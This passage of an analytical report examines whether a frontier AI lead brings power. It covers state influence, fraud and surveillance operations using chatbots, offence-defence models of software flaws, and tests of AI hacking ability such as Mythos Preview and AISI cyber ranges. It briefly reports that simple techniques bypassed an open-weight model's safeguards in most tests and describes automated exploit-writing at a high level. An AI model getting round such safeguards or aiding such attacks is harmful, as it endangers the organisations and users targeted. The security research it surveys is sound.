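Frontier developers can't easily stop such work by refusing to help. ChatGPT declined to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user's reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local computers. Platforms did more to hinder the campaign. The user reported that they removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, and OpenAI found few signs that anybody had paid attention to the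 rest.

Fraud also depends on finding the right victims. A network probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". A chatbot greeted those who clicked, and staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims for increasingly large payments. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

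AI saves scammers labour and lets them work in languages they don't speak. They also need advertising, contact details and a way to collect the money, which other companies can deny them. OpenAI judges that how a scam reaches its targets significantly affects whether it succeeds, however much AI the scammers use. A scammer whose adverts keep getting blocked may gain more from a new advertising account than from a better model.

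### Surveillance and censorship

Governments that spy on their citizens used to need many people to read what they collected. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

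For this work, a model has to understand the language and sort people with tolerable accuracy. The government also needs data. A single consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to engineer a system that could intercept communications on all of the country's mobile networks. Many people could get a model to write similar software, but few have access to a country's phone networks.

A government also needs a way to act on what it learns. One operation aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants among people in Syria linked to Uyghur fighters. It looked for targets whose relatives still lived in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. As Anthropic notes, only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

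Better models can still matter a lot when police are looking for a few people among millions. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 1,000 of whom are organising against the government. A model that identifies 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 900 correct names and about 100,000 wrong ones. If the police can investigate only 1,000 people a month, most of their work is wasted. A model that finds the same share of organisers but wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else produces about 10,000 wrong names, so each investigation is roughly nine times as likely to find an organiser.

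Adequate AI is more clearly sufficient for propaganda than for surveillance. A government can partly make up for a weaker model by having AI investigate each flagged name again before the police get involved. If the government's aim is to frighten people, it may also not care much about mistakes.

Censors need control over the places where people publish. Chinese users had Claude score posts and news articles by political sensitivity. A government could use such scores to delete posts automatically on a platform it controls, but it needs other methods on foreign platforms. The Chinese operation that OpenAI described filed abusive complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed.

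People can make censorship harder by using coded language, which a model has to learn to recognise, or by moving to encrypted messaging. A better model doesn't help a censor who can't read the messages. The censor then has to join the group or break into somebody's phone, and a frontier lead in cyber skills may help with the break-in.

### Office work and the demand for better models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. This is some evidence that adequate AI isn't enough for ordinary business tasks, because if it were, companies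 should switch to the cheapest model that can do them.

Buyers may have other reasons to prefer closed models, such as reliability or trust in the supplier, so this doesn't show that they want more intelligence. Stronger evidence is that many companies responded to falling prices by buying better models instead of just saving money. A later version of the paper, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that companies also switch quickly, with demand for an improved model settling within a few weeks of its release.

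Even routine work can justify a better model, because mistakes often cost more than tokens. Suppose a company uses AI to process 10,000 invoices a month. A cheap model costs $100, a better one costs $1,000, and each mistake costs $50 to correct. The better model recovers the extra $900 if it prevents 18 mistakes, or about one per 550 invoices. If the company were sorting internal emails and each mistake cost $1, the better model would have to prevent 900 mistakes.

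This may help explain why Demirer and colleagues find that demand for intelligence varies widely between uses and that no single model dominates. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar divide in prices. The price of economy models halves about every 1.1 years, but flagship prices have not fallen steadily, because models that reason at length cost about 31 times as much on average as those that don't.

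These data come mostly from companies that build software on top of AI models, and they don't show how well each task was done. They are also weak evidence about power. A company that processes invoices more accurately saves money, but its competitors can buy the same model. Messy records or slow approval procedures are then more likely to limit the company than the quality of its AI.

### Long relationships and popular assistants

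Most persuasion experiments measure one conversation with a stranger. Someone who consults the same assistant every day for years may come to trust it on questions they can't check themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. If the 1.9 points left after several months simply added up, ten conversations would shift opinion by 19 points. But later conversations might add very little, or the person might hear the other side in between.

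A frontier lead could help a company influence people even if its model is no more persuasive than the second best, because people may choose an assistant for its help with work or health. The company would then already have an audience, which a propagandist with an adequate model would have to build from nothing. An assistant that changed the views of one in 200 of its 100 million users would change 500,000 minds, while a campaign chatbot that persuaded a tenth of the 50,000 people who talked to it would change 5,000.

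Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies behind the best models could also favor one side in contests between their customers, by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This would give the companies power even if every customer had equal access. Chen and colleagues saw little sign of such favoritism, since the models almost always argued for the side they were given. Customers who noticed a bias could switch to another model, but a subtle bias might be hard to notice.

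Today's models are adequate for propaganda, but as detectors improve, propagandists may need newer ones to escape them. Propagandists already ask models to remove telltale signs of AI writing, and one platform built for use in Malaysia ran about a thousand fake accounts that behaved normally for a while before they posted propaganda.

But investigators often find influence operations through clues other than the quality of the writing. Anthropic's investigators connected the French agency's 70 sites through their shared hosting and noticed that the sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. More convincing prose would not have hidden either clue, though a more capable model might have planned the operation better.

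### When everybody can do it

Many people can now run a persuasive chatbot, but not all of them gain power by doing so. Suppose two parties' chatbots talk to the same voters, and one moves opinion by 12 points while the other moves it by 10 in the opposite direction. If the effects simply subtract, the first party gains 2 points, compared with the 12 it would have gained if the other party had no chatbot. Each party has a strong reason to use AI, but most of what they spend on it goes toward offsetting the other's influence.

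Fraud doesn't cancel out in the same way. A second scammer may compete for some of the same victims, but doesn't return the money the first one took. Surveillance is also one-sided, since dissidents with the same model as the police still can't tap phone networks or arrest anyone.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might still help small charities and grassroots activists compete better against established rivals. A charity that could never afford professional canvassers can now run a chatbot instead. In the 2026 study, people could give Save the Children up to £1. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But a richer charity can run the same chatbot and pay to reach many more people with it.

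## The balance between attack and defence

When rivals have equally good AI, the result depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. The effects of opposing campaigns' chatbots partly cancel out, but a fraud victim with the same model as the scammer may still lose the money. The balance largely determines whether wide availability of AI makes people safer.

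### From armies to AI

The concept comes from the study of war. As Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two parts of it in 1978: how effective money spent on attack is compared with money spent on defence, and how much a country gains by moving first. Jervis argued that when attack is easier, countries feel more threatened by one another and are more tempted to strike first. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, left out the advantage of moving first and defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage.

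The same ratio can describe attacks that use AI. Suppose a company with the world's best AI spends $10 million a year on computer security. At 3:1, an attacker would need $30 million, which few criminals have. At 1:100, $100,000 would be enough, and thousands of groups could raise it.

The number of attackers matters too. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 1% chance of breaking in, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If better defences cut each group's chance to one in 100,000, the chance that any of them succeeds falls to about 1%. Many attackers with merely adequate AI can therefore hurt even the strongest actor when attacks take few resources. If effective defence takes few resources, widely available AI helps people protect themselves, including against the frontier leader.

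### Leaders who attack and leaders who defend

The value of a frontier lead also depends on whether its holder is attacking or defending.

| | Attack is cheap | Defence is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **The frontier actor attacks** | It can hurt almost anyone, but followers with adequate AI can hit back | Followers with adequate AI can hold out unless the lead is very large |
| **The frontier actor defends** | Many weaker attackers can still hurt it | It is fairly safe, and so are others with adequate defences |

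The diffusion argument is strongest when defence is cheap, because adequate AI is then enough to protect followers. The dominance doctrine depends on the leader being able to attack in a way that leaves followers unable to retaliate, which makes moving first important again. People who expect AI to produce cheap, unstoppable weapons worry most about the lower-left case.

An actor can be in several of these situations at once because its opponents have different capabilities. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that only some attackers will exploit frontier capabilities early, while many criminals use packaged services that adapt known attacks. A bank may be able to stop the packaged attacks cheaply and still be vulnerable to an intelligence agency with a frontier model.

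### When more investment helps attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more. A wall along half a border does little good because an attacker can go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the benefit. In their models of both invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

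Their cyber model concerns *zero-days*, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each with probability *a*, and defenders find and fix each with probability *d*. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 × a × (1 − d)

| Attackers' ability (a) | Defenders' ability (d) | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
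| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 |

When both sides are bad at finding flaws, attackers find only ten, nine of which defenders have missed. If a better model raises both abilities to 0.5, the number of usable flaws nearly triples. If a still better model raises both to 0.9, the number falls back to nine because defenders have fixed almost everything. A head start matters much more than either change. Attackers can use 81 flaws if only they have the best model, and just one if only defenders have it.

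A single flaw may be enough for a break-in, so a system with few flaws isn't always safe. But attackers usually need several steps to complete an attack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that each step gives defenders an opportunity to detect them. If defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each of ten steps, only about 11% of attacks go unnoticed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that the later phase, which favours defenders, will occur where enough investment lets defenders cover every point of attack and a fully covered point is safe, so they don't expect it everywhere. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they could form a solid wall.

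### Overlapping discoveries and missing fixes

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, so defenders are as likely to have fixed a flaw that attackers find as any other flaw. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. Suppose there are 100 flaws and *a* and *d* are both 0.5, but defenders have fixed 80% of the flaws that attackers find. Attackers can then use 10 flaws instead of 25.

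A frontier lead could have the opposite effect. If defenders fix 90 flaws and attackers find ten, the formula predicts one usable flaw. But if the attackers' model is better at finding the kinds of flaws the defenders' model misses, all ten could be usable.

The formula also counts a flaw as harmless once a fix exists, although a fix protects only those who install it. If users install only half of the fixes, the number of usable flaws becomes 100a(1 − d/2). Equal abilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 then leave 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5 usable flaws. The phase that favours defenders disappears, and 50 flaws stay usable even if both sides find every flaw. In this model, the phase returns only if users install more than half of the fixes. A defender's head start also helps less, leaving 5.5 usable flaws instead of one.

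Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a security researcher who used GPT-4 to turn a published fix into a working attack. If *a* and *d* are both 0.5 and half the fixes are installed, attackers who learned about every fixed flaw this way could use 50 flaws instead of 37.5.

Defenders can also find flaws faster than they can fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a US government competition in which one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in a large body of software but fixed only 61%. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. It finds that defenders who improve only their patching can still fall behind a growing number of attackers, because they are then limited by how fast they discover flaws.

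New flaws also keep appearing, whereas the example has a fixed stock of 100. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model flaws as a queue in which each one waits until a defender fixes it or an attacker exploits it. Suppose ten flaws appear each month and attackers reach two of them first. If flaws then appear, get fixed and get exploited twice as fast, there will be 20 flaws and four successful attacks a month. Yun and colleagues find that the rise in attacks can be more than proportional. Equal automation on both sides can therefore leave defenders worse off, even if they still reach the same share of flaws first.

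### The adaptation buffer

A frontier lead can give defenders a head start if most attackers cannot use the best models for a while. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier ones an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

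Governments may be able to limit who reaches the frontier, because doing so takes huge clusters of chips. But a particular attack needs only a fixed level of capability, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner therefore argues that keeping the capability scarce would require more and more intrusive controls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough.

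Toner would rather lengthen the buffer and use it well. Developers can make it end later by keeping new models private for a time, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities. During the buffer, governments could help power companies improve their security, and software makers could build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive tools. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had proposed the broader aim of reducing the harm that society should expect from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

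Because of the buffer, one actor's lead can protect other people if the leader shares its defensive benefits. Anthropic's decision to give selected partners early access to Mythos fits this strategy. But a lag of six or seven months, though perhaps long enough to write fixes, may be too short to replace old equipment. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and warns that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

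### Whom withholding delays

A developer that withholds a model to create a buffer also keeps it from many defenders. With Commey's illustrative baseline rates, well-resourced attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years, so withholding delays the defenders about four and a half months longer. Withholding is more effective against opportunistic attackers, who have little chance of finding a substitute.

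One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. This creates a head start only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, Commey shows that the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

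At the baseline values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders succeed 60% of the time with a six-month window and 70% with a one-year window. Even with an unlimited window, they would succeed only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise the six-month figure to 80%, so helping defenders act faster can improve their chances more than giving them more time.

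Commey compares this policy, the defender-first window, with permanent control, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards, but safeguards may still deter casual misuse. At the baseline values, the defender-first window narrowly does best. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards do best in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%.

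These shares are not probabilities. When Commey allows the assumptions to vary more widely, the share for permanent control rises to 32%. If release could cause a large enough irreversible loss, control is better than release no matter how quickly attackers find substitutes.

### Organisations that don't use available defences

Murphy and Stone argue that most discussions of the cyber balance assume defenders like Google, which have the staff and motivation to adopt new tools. They call organisations that lag far behind "trailing-edge". In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

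The breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax shows how much harm one unpatched system can cause. In March 2017, Equifax learned of a serious flaw and updated most of its systems within days, but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automated updates and a full inventory of the company's systems.

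Many badly defended organisations have escaped attack because skilled hackers had more profitable ways to spend their time. Suppose an attack on a small firm earns $2,000 on average but takes $5,000 of a hacker's time. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes profitable to attack even though its defences are no worse than before.

AI can help these organisations too. Murphy and Stone think an automatic inventory would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application, and smaller firms benefit when their suppliers make safer software. But firms still have to fit many of the tools into their own systems, often with too few security staff. *Sovereign by necessity?* extends the argument to countries.

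Slow adoption prevents a leader from quickly transforming an economy, but it also leaves defenders exposed to attackers who can use a new model right away. Widely available AI protects most people and organisations only if they, or their suppliers, use it for defence.

### Goals and organisations

The science and technology studies scholar Rebecca Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that it makes sense to discuss the balance only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between specific adversaries, and not as a fixed property of a technology. Slayton blames most failures of cyber defence on poor management. Yun and colleagues provide some support for this. In their simulations, based on real flaws in open-source software, allocating the same maintenance budget better cut the average number of unfixed flaws by more than 90%.

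The balance depends on the attacker's goal, because breaking into a computer is much easier than causing precise physical damage. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet, the US-Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers' greatest expense was intelligence about how the plant worked. AI may reduce the cost of writing such an attack, but a model can't easily obtain knowledge that engineers have never written down. Even an expensive attack may be worthwhile. Both sides valued the fate of the nuclear programme at far more than they spent on Stuxnet, so we can't predict from costs alone whether an attack will happen.

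Garfinkel and Dafoe also define the balance relative to a particular objective, type of conflict and set of actors, so Slayton's objection doesn't refute their model. But the objection undermines general claims that AI favours attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars have no consensus but seem to lean towards thinking cyber conflict favours offence.

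How researchers define success also affects the results. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. It found no statistically significant difference between the agents' success at attack and at defence when a successful defence also had to keep services running.

### Why biology may be harder to defend

Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, test, manufacture and distribute, and some people will refuse it. Deaths are also permanent, unlike the loss of files that have a backup. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, but their condition that defenders can cover every point of attack seems hard to meet if each new disease needs its own vaccine.

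Attackers face obstacles too. Murphy and Stone note that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while a cyberattack requires only a laptop. Governments can use this obstacle by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Such measures come closer to covering every point of attack because they don't depend on predicting which disease will appear.

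The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but did not show that they would. Toner judged in 2025 that the adaptation buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun. If open-weight models are only six or seven months behind the frontier in biology too, much of that buffer may have passed.

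## Finding software vulnerabilities before others do

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to publicly release an AI model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Competitors soon had similar models, and government institutes tested many of them, so the following months provide good evidence of what a frontier lead is worth.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

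Several people have to act before a zero-day flaw stops being dangerous. Someone has to find suspicious code and confirm that the flaw is real, usually by making the program crash or misbehave. They then report it privately to the program's *maintainers*, the developers responsible for it, who check the report and write, test and publish a fix. Every user then has to install the fix.

An attacker who finds the same flaw can skip most of this and needs only an *exploit*, a working method for using the flaw to break in, steal data or crash a machine. Defenders therefore need a head start long enough to complete the whole process, not just the search.

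### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar models to reach people who would misuse them, so it tried to create an adaptation buffer. It gave Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, among them Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, with up to $100 million in free usage.

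*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search worked. A copy of the model received a program and its source code, with a short instruction to find a vulnerability. It read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

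A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Mythos Preview's lead was largest in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight, and by morning it had written a complete exploit.

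Fixing the flaws took much longer. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic hired security professionals to check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with bad ones. In a sample of 198 reports, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time.

By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) gave no total for fixes, but described checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck. Anthropic also extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200, but it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Its lead had given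 Anthropic the power to decide whose software got checked first. In October, it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify.

### A rival within weeks

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The Last Ones is a range with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

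OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI's narrower tests, which cover single skills such as finding a weakness in a website, could barely separate the two models. On the six longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on tokens. Both models made their jump in April, as AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

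A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete a harder range, Cooling Tower. The difference between six successes and three could easily be due to chance, but the Cooling Tower result suggests that Anthropic still had some advantage. However, Anthropic was no longer the only company with such a capable model, so keeping Mythos Preview private could delay attackers only as long as rivals' safeguards also held.

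### Whether older models could have found the same flaws

Anthropic's announcement left open how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the method. Within two days, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE had published an experiment on this question, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, cut out the *function* containing each one (a small block of code that does one job) and showed it to eight mostly small or open-weight models. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published a week later, the code-scanning company Semgrep gave three leading closed models and two models from Chinese developers eight tries each at the same two flaws. The models saw the whole file in one test and only the function in another.

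| Flaw | Fort: function only | Semgrep: function only | Semgrep: whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (17 years old) | All 8 models recognised it | The 3 closed models recognised it in all 24 runs | 2 of 40 runs named the right function as the main problem |
| OpenBSD (27 years old) | 1 of 8 models explained it fully | Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each explained it fully once in 8 runs | 1 of 40 runs named the right function as the main problem |

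Fort's experiment shows that small models can often recognise a flaw once somebody has located it. One that recognised the FreeBSD flaw had only 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens. But the small models had help deciding where to look, while Mythos Preview had to decide for itself. They also raised many false alarms. When Fort showed six models the fixed FreeBSD function, they still reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. If a program has 10,000 functions and a model wrongly flags a tenth of them, the program's maintainers get 1,000 false reports along with a handful of real ones.

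Semgrep's whole-file test is closer to a real search, but eight tries with a simple prompt are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that finds a particular flaw in 5% of runs would miss it all eight times about two thirds of the time. In a thousand runs, like the ones Anthropic paid for, it would find the flaw about 50 times. The user would then have to separate those 50 reports from the wrong ones, for example by running the program to see if the attack works.

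Niels Provos, a security engineer who added flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, has since built a system that looks for software flaws. As Provos explains on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, one agent coordinates others that propose and test possible flaws, and a shared journal records what they have tried. Provos reproduced the OpenBSD flaw with older Claude models, but had to steer them and already knew where the flaw was.

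The system's new discoveries are stronger evidence. It found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 found one that had been in a widely used library for 18 years. Searching one project cost $30 to $150. However, a smaller model that Provos tried couldn't run the system, and Provos used a stronger Claude model to work out how dangerous the GLM discovery was.

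Good tools can therefore make up for part of a frontier lead once a model passes a threshold. None of these experiments shows how many of Mythos Preview's thousands of flaws another model would have found. Carlini and colleagues made the best comparison by running several Claude models on the same roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, about twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten programs, compared with none for Opus 4.6. On this evidence, Mythos Preview had a moderate advantage at noticing flaws and a very large one at turning them into serious attacks.

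AISLE and Semgrep sell security tools, so they benefit if people think tools matter more than models, and Anthropic, which sells models, benefits if people think the opposite.

### How far behind open-weight models were

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The seven-month estimate comes from cyber ranges, where models could use 100 million tokens. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

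Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the ranges but was comparable to Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

These lags look backwards. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models that came just before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so its results couldn't show how long open-weight models would take to match the April jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in July, provided some evidence. AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Together with AISI's earlier tests, the results on The Last Ones were:

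| Model | Date | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version (closed) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models (closed) | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

On average, Kimi K3 did about as well as a closed model from five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate, but it was much further behind at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Chrome, the best closed models gained the ability to run their own code on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

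Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent tests by Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits.

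In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than three months later, and under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. These release dates don't show that the two models are equally good. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines results from cyber tests into one index for Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A follower can thus acquire a dangerous ability before it matches the leader's overall score. The difference between Epoch AI's October figure and AISI's July figure isn't evidence of a growing lag, since the two are based on different tests and models.

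### Two warnings in eight days

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend themselves, published two notices that seem to support opposite sides of the debate about frontier leads. The notice of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about attacks that are already happening. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models.

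The attackers used no new weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, so they could find a forgotten password or key within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were easy to detect, and the NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. A better model would have added little, because the attackers' AI was good enough to search for mistakes organisations had already made.

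On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* drew attention to frontier AI. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company with good security. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

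Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Almost any criminal could afford either amount, so access was a much bigger obstacle than money. OpenAI's public versions have safeguards against such use, which AISI had switched off for the tests.

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was watching the network and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the agency thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't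 meet basic standards. It expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

The notices are compatible because they concern different targets. Cheap models are enough against an organisation that has left a known weakness open, but a few months of progress took models from never succeeding to succeeding every time against a network like Zero Energy.

### Which attacks needed the best model

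Tests by the security company Irregular also suggest that having a frontier model matters most for hard targets. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model may have to discover a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither solved any of the most difficult challenges. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made progress on the FrontierCyber tasks but completed none.

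Provos's results are an exception, because an open-weight model found a new flaw in important software. But finding a flaw isn't the same as carrying out an attack with it. Irregular thinks open-weight models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack security knowledge.

Attackers can avoid searching for vulnerabilities by studying security fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code of some Firefox fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A user who just opened a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords. This kind of attack would probably have needed a frontier model in April, but by August anyone could download a model capable of it.

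### Whether the head start helped

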